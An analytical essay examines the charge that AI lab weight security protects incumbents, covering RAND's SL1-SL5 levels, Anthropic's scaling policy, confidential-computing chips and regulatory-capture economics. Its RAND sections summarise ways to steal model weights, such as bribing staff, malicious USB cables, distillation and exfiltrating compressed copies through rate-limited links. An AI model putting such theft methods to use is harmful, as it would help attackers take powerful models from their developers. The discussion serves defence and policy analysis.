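# The charge that AI lab security protects incumbents and closed models

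## The charge against lab security and the terms it uses

AI lab security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from stealing an AI developer's models and research secrets. Since 2023, many people in AI safety and national security have urged the leading developers to tighten it. Under the most demanding proposals, a lab could withstand the intelligence service of a major state. Open-source advocates and people who study competition charge that these demands burden small developers, make publishing a model look reckless, and let the companies already in the lead (the incumbents) write rules that suit them.

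The dispute was public by November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. During the summit, Platformer published *The case for a little AI regulation*, which addressed the argument that regulation would help only the biggest companies. It replied that some safety rules are meant only to improve safety, and that even challengers to those companies were asking governments to step in.

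### Weights, and who holds them

A thief would be after the file containing an AI model's weights, the numerical settings that hold what the model has learned. Training adjusts an enormous number of these settings until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Finding the right weights is expensive, but copying them costs little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. In the law article *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that rivals can use openly available AI to save themselves years of work and billions of dollars. Stealing a model's weights would give rivals the same shortcut.

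The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. People often call such models "open source", but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note, most come without the training data or the code that produced them. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer.)

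*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Princeton and Stanford, lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot take them back and cannot easily see what people do with them. A closed developer that discovers abuse can block the account or withdraw the model, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither, and users can train away the model's safeguards. Running and retraining the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of open models at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

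### Three things called security

In this debate the word "security" covers at least three aims, and much of the confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

One aim is to protect model weights from theft, through access controls, staff vetting and hardened computers. RAND, an American research organisation, grades labs from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker they can withstand. A different aim is to stop people with legitimate access from using a model to cause harm, through refusals trained into the model, filters and account monitoring. National security is broader than either aim. It concerns a state's position against its rivals, so a government may worry about theft, about published models, or about its own industry's dependence on foreign ones.

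An argument for protecting model weights from theft can shift into an argument against publishing them. The reasoning is that a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, so its developer must keep the weights from thieves. Publishing the weights would then be the worst security failure of all, because it gives them to everyone, including thieves.

The conclusion does not follow, because theft overrides the owner's decision about who may have the model, whereas publication is such a decision. Publication may be a bad decision, but that depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it, not on how the model is secured. A developer can consistently guard a model until the day of release, publish it, and guard a stronger one permanently. An appeal to national security relies on a further unstated premise, that the rival state has nothing as good.

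Critics of lab security can make the same mistake in reverse. Evidence that published models have done little harm does not show that a lab may leave its strongest unreleased system lightly guarded.

### Marginal risk

The sliding argument leaves out a comparison that Kapoor and colleagues show how to make. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models increase harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if every criminal could already write one.

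*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, identifies existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add (the marginal risk), assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, such as automated searches for software flaws. That judgement concerned the models of early 2024, and they expected it to change as models and defences changed. The 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub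 and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, but most were academics or worked for non-profits.

Developers have since taken up the idea. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared it with closed models and with three open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. According to the paper, this comparison carried more weight than in earlier releases because little can be done once weights are out.

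If a new model is considered acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, the baseline for acceptable danger can rise with each release. Even if each step looks harmless, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse does not prove safety, and calls for safety assurances before powerful open releases.

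The same reasoning applies to theft, though people rarely apply it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier and that it is unclear how much risk they add over closed ones. If so, someone who steals frontier weights gets roughly the capabilities that the public will have within a year. Whether that head start justifies very expensive defences depends on how much the stolen model can do that open-weight models can't yet.

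### Four claims in one charge

The charge against lab security is really four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. The cost claim: security duties cost small firms relatively more than large ones.
2. The stigma claim: guarding weights as secrets makes publishing them look reckless.
3. The standards claim: the leading firms shape the standards that everyone else must meet.
4. The motive claim: those who advocate security intend these effects.

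Evidence for the cost claim would come from firms' financial accounts and the text of the rules. The accounts would show what compliance costs and how much of that is the same for a firm of any size. The rules would show the coverage threshold, which is the level of computing power, spending, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. If a rule exempts small firms, the claim largely fails for that rule, however burdensome the duties are. Data on which firms enter or leave the market after a rule takes effect are better evidence than forecasts made beforehand.

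The stigma claim is harder to test. Researchers can check whether a rule exempts, ignores or forbids published weights, and then track whether developers stop publishing and what reasons they give. But a developer may also close its models because it wants to sell them.

The best evidence for the standards claim is the drafting history, which shows who sat on the committee, whose wording survived, and whether the final standard matches what a leading firm was already doing. A match is suggestive at most, because the firm with the most to lose may have worked out the best practice first. Showing motive would take private documents, or a gap between what a firm says in public and what it tells legislators. A firm's support for a rule that hurts it would be evidence against a self-serving motive.

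### How a safety rule can enrich the firms it binds

Economists had a theory of this long before AI labs existed. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. This idea is now called regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve an industry, or its leading firms, over the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

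One of Stigler's examples is the weight limit on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000 pounds. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found that they were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened railways most, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks. Road quality is also a public reason for a limit, since heavy trucks damage bad roads, so the same limit could protect both the highway and the railway.

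Regulatory capture does not always favour the biggest firm. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the mechanism that the cost claim relies on. A dominant firm can gain from an expense that falls on all firms, including itself, if the expense hurts its rivals more. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. With its output held fixed, the dominant firm gains if its rivals' cutbacks raise the market price by more than the expense raises its own average cost.

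Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security duty costs every developer $20 million a year. A leader with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents for each, while a challenger with one million pays $20. The cost is fixed, so adding a subscriber costs neither company more than before. The duty reduces competition by pushing some challengers out and discouraging others from entering. If the leader can then charge each subscriber 21 cents more a year without losing any, it gains more than the duty costs it.

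*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) extends the model and lists lobbying for regulation among the available tactics. It also finds that these tactics can raise or lower overall welfare. Its formula has a separate term for effects outside the market, which the paper leaves open in the general case. Nearly everything that advocates of a security rule care about, such as preventing an attack, would fall under that term. The model can therefore show that a rule favours incumbents without showing that it is a bad rule.

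Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the politics of such rules their best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He observed that laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays had support from Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and from bootleggers, who wanted a day without legal competition. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

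Yandle's Baptists mean what they say, so anyone who makes that comparison concedes that at least part of the coalition for lab security is sincere. The story also leaves open whether Sunday closing was a good policy.

The fact that a rule benefits large firms is poor evidence of the motive behind it, because any duty with a large fixed cost favours large firms, whatever its proposer intended. Stigler's analysis of oil import quotas suggests a better test. The official reason for the quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, was national defence. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply and left the profits with the treasury. In his account, refiners preferred quotas to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the subsidy with every new entrant. By analogy, suppose two rules protect model weights equally well, but one exempts small developers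 or pays for their defences. If an incumbent fights for the other rule, there is some reason to suspect that it wants to protect its position. That suspicion applies only to that firm, not to the researchers who may have asked for security years earlier.

### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a careful study of capture in AI policy, tends to count against the popular version of the charge. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Both parts are necessary, so lobbying counts as capture only when it makes policy worse for the public, for example by severely weakening a good rule.

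They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One, a think tank executive, said AI companies were not seeking regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. Another, an economist, thought talk of regulatory barriers made no sense given "billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

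This is a small sample of opinion, selected partly by convenience, from a period when no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Wei also held a fellowship at RAND, which has a stake in the security debate. One of the two reasons for doubt is much weaker now, because the leading developers sell their models on a very large scale. The economist's point holds up better, but only for firms that train frontier models. It gives no reassurance to small companies that adapt and republish someone else's model, if a rule also covers those companies.

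The interviews support the standards claim more than the cost claim. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, and some worried that companies' voluntary safety commitments were becoming the template for law. A former congressional staffer said this appeals to a large company because it can write its existing practice into regulation, avoid new spending, and force competitors up to the same level. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusers. They cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, among the corporate figures whose talk of capture seems to serve their own interests.

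Thomas Metcalf comes closer to the charge in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025). Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposed remedies. The article is a conceptual argument and a warning about what could happen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, draws on it for three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the firms they regulate, and concentrated resources. Lab security fits all three fairly well. Few people outside the leading labs know how their defences work, so a government that wants a standard has to ask the labs.

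The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports a larger count, 249 cases. The lab's researchers drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an attempt at influence is capture only if it leads to bad policy. A count of patterns in articles cannot show whether it did.

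*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a different reason for scepticism. It opposes a central AI regulator, partly because it fears capture, but finds that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. They have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects pressure from others whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the health care industry.

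### Openness can serve large firms too

Publishing model weights can protect incumbents, as secrecy can. Kapoor and colleagues credit open weights with reducing market concentration, and Tse and colleagues say they lower barriers to entry. Both claims are plausible for firms that build products on top of models, but a firm that tries to make money by training and selling models has a serious problem if a rich competitor gives a good one away. Stigler noted that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. A company that makes its money from advertising or cloud computing may likewise be glad to see models become cheap. Nobel and colleagues accept that openness lets in startups and researchers, but they warn that technology giants can also use it to entrench their power.

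Openness also helps companies with regulators. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine the legal effects of practices that companies present as protective. They find that companies use open-source releases to seek exemptions from regulation, and exploit the vagueness of "open" for competitive advantage. Similarly, interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had pressed for a broad open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. Two of them separately mentioned Mistral, a French developer. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

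Yew and Judge distinguish what a practice does from whether the people behind it are sincere, and say that the technologies they discuss may still protect the public as advertised. Open release and lab security both deserve this fair treatment. A large firm's commitment to openness also may not be permanent. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called open-source AI the path forward. A year later, Nobel and colleagues note, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

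## RAND's security levels and the demand that labs guard their weights

A leak of Meta's model weights made weight security a public issue. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within weeks somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall them. In July Meta chose to publish the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

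The same month, seven American companies, including Meta, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments on AI. One was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which excluded published models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a legal duty. VentureBeat reported that developers of certain powerful models had to tell the federal government who owned and held the weights and how they were protecting them. The order did not require them to meet any particular security standard. Until the government set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is more computing than small developers could afford, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

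Neither text settled how much security is enough.

### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that Sella Nevo and five co-authors published in May 2024, gave a detailed answer. It concentrated on weights because a model costs so much more to train than to run. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

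The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They include exploiting out-of-date software, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with guns. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND listed a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The list also includes distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so RAND's idea of theft covers a method that involves no break-in.

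RAND then sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. Experts helped it estimate each class's chance of success with each method, in a single operation against an average technology company. It put bribery's chance of working at no more than 20% for an amateur, 60 to 80% for a crime syndicate and over 80% for a top state. Success means getting closer to the weights, and a full theft may take several steps.

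Each security level answers one class of attacker. A defence enters the scale at the lowest level where the attack it blocks becomes feasible.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical demands | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Logged access, multifactor login, a standard cloud provider | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by an outside firm | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
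| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines, output limits built into hardware, four layers | About 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, eight layers | No figure given |

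At SL3 a lab has to stop its own staff from copying the weights. Researchers may use the model through software that never lets them read the file, on machines cut off from every network, or through a connection too slow to be useful to a thief. In RAND's example, the connection returns 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But a thief may not need the full file. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, a 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size and still works fairly well, and even a quarter of that copy might be dangerous. Together, these reductions cut the time to about 18 years, so RAND advises labs to set their limits with a wide margin.

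The SL3 benchmark also caps the number of people with access. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights through a rate-limited connection, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and everyone with access to the weights undergoes extensive screening every six months.

SL4 changes how the whole company works. The weights are stored on dedicated machines, whose outgoing connections can carry no more than about 5% of the file's size in a year. Phones and laptops are banned from the room. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve one overnight. The lab vets its investors, and the security team can veto product decisions. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot support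 all this. It also expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the required review, in which case the lab must put great effort into securing them or build its own.

At SL5, copies of the weights used for training and research sit on a network with no outside connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any route. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works with the system alone. To serve customers, a lab would need sealed devices that hold the weights and release only the model's answers. RAND knew of no such device. It concluded that SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

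### What the levels would cost

RAND did not price any level, but its team sizes allow a rough estimate. SL3 calls for 24 security staff or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so the share is 5% at companies with 480 or more employees and higher at smaller ones. A start-up of 60 people would need to devote 40% of its staff to security. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees when VentureBeat wrote about it in December 2023, so SL3 would have taken 8% of them and SL4 a third. Assuming a security specialist costs $400,000 a year, an SL4 team of 100 would cost $40 million a year, about half the reported cost of training GPT-4.

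The critics are right that this is a fixed cost, the kind Salop and Scheffman had in mind, but not every small company would have to pay it. RAND wrote for organisations at the frontier and described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It tells companies with modest security needs to rely on commercial products and cloud providers. A start-up that adapts someone else's published model has no secret weights for SL3 to protect, unless it keeps its own version private. A small firm training near the frontier on rented computers has the most to fear. At SL4 it would face both the minimum team size and the limits of standard cloud services, while a company that owns its data centres would have an advantage.

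The effect on research speed is harder to estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about it. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting output, which some considered a very useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to those users. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, gives the researcher full access to the weights and so fails SL3. People studying whether models are safe would therefore be among the first affected by the restrictions.

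The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions about the top levels ranged from the view that SL3 would be enough against everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The most expensive measures therefore rest on the most disputed judgements. RAND's explanation is that the best operations never become public, so anyone who counts only known attacks will underestimate the threat. This is plausible, but a small developer told to bear the cost has no way to check it.

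### The labs' part in the report

RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had previously worked at frontier organisations. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the information security industry and two experts on insider threats. The people RAND thanks by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. No group was made up of small developers or publishers of open models, although a frontier company may also publish open models. RAND paid for the work with gifts from supporters it does not name.

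So people from the leading labs had ample opportunity to shape the scale, and at least one lab has since incorporated it into its own policy. This partly supports the standards claim, but it falls well short of capture as Wei and colleagues use the term, which requires that the influence made the result worse for the public.

The report's contents are evidence against the charge that it protects incumbents. Companies trying to turn their existing practice into a standard would have little reason to help write one whose top level none of them could reach. RAND kept the measures that reduce productivity most, though they were the most controversial. It also disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible when there were documented cases of it. The more likely danger is that lab staff persuaded RAND to weaken the requirements. A breakdown of opinions by employer would settle the matter,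 but RAND didn't publish one.

RAND's security levels would probably have been worse without the labs' knowledge of how researchers use weights from day to day. But RAND could easily have included a few developers from outside the leading companies, and it is fair to criticize it for not doing so.

### Theft and the choice to publish

RAND's chapter on scope excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, there is no value in guarding particular copies. For future models, it says the decision to publish should take into account whether their risks justify controlling access. This is close to asking about marginal risk, though RAND does not say what the risks should be compared with.

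RAND's report does not treat publication as reckless, but two details lean in that direction. RAND suggests that labs might apply its measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed, which makes secrecy the starting point. It also describes how a spy might recruit an employee who believes the company should be more transparent, by inventing a story to suit that belief. RAND does not single out openness, since it says the same of employees who want AI progress to slow down. Nor does it advise labs to monitor employees for their opinions, though a nervous security team could conclude that they should.

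The best reply to the stigma claim is that security preserves the developer's choice to publish, while theft removes it. RAND's introduction counts one, arguably two, known leaks of leading models: Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies publish open weights, but the leaks stopped them from choosing when to release these models, under what licence and in which version. Theft also doesn't normally give open-source developers access to a model, because a state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself.

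The reply works well for a lab that sets its own security policy, but it is weaker when a government imposes the security. A company that sells access to a closed model can spread the cost of guarding it over the model's whole commercial life, while a developer that plans to publish its model has only the months before release to benefit from the same staff and facilities. A legal duty to protect unreleased weights would therefore give the open developer less for its money, even if the same rules applied to both.

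If a law requires SL4 for a model because of what a thief could do with it, the regulator will ask why the developer should be free to publish the same weights. That is a good question for a model that dangerous, and the answer may well be that nobody should publish it. The stigma claim is stronger if SL4 becomes the default for models whose dangers nobody has measured.

### "Security comes from being open"

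People on both sides made their case to VentureBeat in December 2023, when RAND had issued only an interim version of its report. Clinton said he spent almost half his time protecting one file, the weights of Anthropic's model Claude. He was less concerned about intellectual property than about powerful technology reaching the wrong people. Nevo thought it plausible that within two years models would matter greatly to national security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

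William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late because people already knew how to train models, the open-source community was catching up, and nobody could withdraw the weights already in circulation. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected to the principle. He said security usually comes from being open, because anyone can look. Relying on obscurity is widely considered bad practice.

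They disagreed less than it seems. Clinton accepted that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first. Falcon was right that published weights cannot be recalled, but that is no reason to leave next year's model unguarded. Nevo's forecast held up reasonably well, at least judging by Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The company found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still well below its threshold for help with weapons but improving, and expected later models to be near or past it soon. In May 2025, about 17 months after the article, Anthropic activated stricter protections against theft and misuse.

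Patry's argument is sound in software and cryptography. A well-designed system stays secure even when attackers know how it works, so engineers publish the design and let outsiders look for faults. But they keep the key secret, and weights are more like the key, or the data it protects, than like the design.

Inspection also works differently on weights. A programmer reading source code can find and correct a faulty line, and users then install the correction. Nobody can read weights that way. A researcher may discover by experiment that a model will help with a crime, but cannot point to the line responsible. If the developer retrains the model, copies already downloaded don't change, and people who want the harmful behaviour will keep the old version. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told VentureBeat that a flaw in an open-source operating system mostly hurts the people who installed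 it, so they have a reason to fix it, while the victims of a misused model are usually other people, such as the targets of a deepfake scam.

Patry is partly right. Outside researchers can learn things from weights that they could never learn by sending questions to a closed model, and Falcon expected such work to yield better defensive tools. The principle also applies in full to the software that guards the weights. RAND wants outside testers to see a lab's security design and code from SL3 upwards, although at SL4 it would also keep sensitive details of the system from the public. Even in software, openness can both harm and help security. RAND cites xz, a widely used open-source compression tool in which somebody planted a backdoor after becoming a trusted contributor to the project. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024, partly because he could examine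 the code.

### Chips that hold the key

Encrypting the weights does not fully protect them, because a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and anyone who controls the computer then can copy them. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed addressing this with AI chips that would keep the weights encrypted until they reached the chip, and with weights that only authorised parties' chips could decrypt.

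Designs of this sort, known as confidential computing, generally work as follows.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the chip's identity.
2. Before a job starts, the chip signs a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running.
3. A server belonging to the owner of the weights checks the statement against a list of authorised chips and approved software.
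4. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights, locked so that only that chip can open it.
5. The chip decrypts the weights internally, runs the model and passes on only the answers.

A thief who copies the file, or takes over the computer around the chip, gets only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, and many raised it independently. RAND added that the chip must run only audited code that cannot send the weights out, and that it must resist physical tampering, which the AI chips of 2024 did not.

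Defenders of open models have reason to be uneasy, because a chip that can check whether it has permission to decrypt a model could, with different software, check whether it has permission to run one. Games consoles already block programs that the manufacturer has not signed. If chipmakers or governments controlled the list of approved models, they could block open-weight models without any law against publishing them.

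OpenAI's proposal would not stop chips from running open models. The key belongs to the owner of the weights and protects only that owner's file. Published weights are not encrypted, so a chip can load them without anyone's approval. To block them, the manufacturer would have to make the chip reject anything without an approved signature. That would be a separate decision and easy to notice, but it would be easier to carry out once every chip had an identity and regularly reported what it runs. A commitment by manufacturers that unencrypted models will always run would address most of the fear that they will be blocked, without weakening weight security.

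### Whether the labs treat security as an advantage

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, that AI labs treated security as an afterthought. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps the best protected, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. One would expect the leading labs to have adopted strict security quickly if it helped them. Aschenbrenner also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese. Andreessen's firm is among the most vocal in warning of regulatory capture. The two complaints are in tension, because labs that neglect security are not, so far, using it to keep anyone out.

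Aschenbrenner explains labs' neglect of security as a commons problem. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may fall behind its competitors, though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. This gives labs an honest reason to want a common rule, but a particular rule could still favor some labs over others. A requirement that every lab have a security team of at least 24 people, for example, would set small labs back more than large ones, unlike a uniform 10% slowdown, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

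His chapter also contains the plainest statement of who gains. He expected a few American labs to pull far ahead of other companies, other countries and open models, with "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more" in computing power, unless their methods leaked. His concern is China, but the same secrecy keeps those methods from American start-ups and open-source developers, who a few years earlier could read about such methods in published papers.

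Aschenbrenner also goes much further than RAND, which addresses only weights and leaves room for publication. He would treat both the weights and the research behind them as national defence secrets, and he believes only the government can protect them. Developers would then have no choice about release, so his proposal can't be defended on the grounds that preventing theft preserves that choice. The criticism that lab security means the end of open research therefore applies to his proposal but not to RAND's.

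Anthropic's record shows in more detail how a lab behaves when security becomes expensive. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic activated the ASL-3 measures in May 2025.

That same month Anthropic narrowed the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy page as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons in its changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using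 a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway.

The reasoning is coherent but incomplete, because a foreign state that wants the model for itself needs only one employee's help. Reducing insider risk is a key goal of RAND's SL3, so Anthropic's ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point.

A larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but argued that higher levels might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's verdict on SL5. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security roughly in line with SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. That level of security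 applies once models can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong protections and it has yet to match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

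Both sides of the capture argument can use this history. A company that saw strict security as a commercial weapon would be unlikely to have loosened its own promises. But an incumbent hoping to raise its rivals' costs would also say it will adopt strict security if everyone must. According to a footnote in Section 1 of the policy, whoever decides which developers must justify their safety should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burden. A firm seeking a barrier to entry would want the opposite. However, a footnote commits the company to little, and what it asks of legislators is better evidence.

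Anthropic's published security goals show how far it still has to go. In February 2026 it set a goal of launching ambitious security research projects. By 2 April it had begun work on one of the candidates, a small-scale simulation of what its research would look like under extreme security. In May, according to *Previous goals* (2026), it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, and had begun using some of the controls. It had not concentrated on physical security, but it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments in the near future.

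Anthropic (2026) sets a later deadline for the ordinary improvements. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027, which it calls a public goal, not a firm commitment. The roadmap also says Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is one of the points at which the company recommends SL4 for the whole industry, and it could come months before Anthropic finishes these improvements.

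## What earlier security and privacy rules did to smaller firms

No government has enforced a strict security standard on AI labs for long enough to show how it affects small ones, but other industries have a longer record. The European Union has enforced its data protection law since 2018. The US government has run a security approval programme for cloud services since 2011, and in the 1990s it tried to stop exports of strong encryption. All these rules put similar duties on firms of very different sizes, though none is much like RAND's SL4.

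### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU to limit what they collect, protect it and, in many cases, get consent. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. The law exempts small firms from very little, so it is a fair test of a rule with no real size cutoff.

Most websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They visited each site through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May, sites were using 15% fewer vendors on average. They tended to keep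 the big ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. The law may still have done lasting harm to small vendors. Sites had been adding vendors for over a decade and might have added more without the law, but Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected sites to compare. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites may have relaxed when they saw no fines, and a strictly enforced rule might have had a longer effect.

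Small vendors may have lost business for reasons other than the cost of compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less of a legal risk. An AI start-up could lose a bank's business for the same reasons, even if it had met a security standard at little cost.

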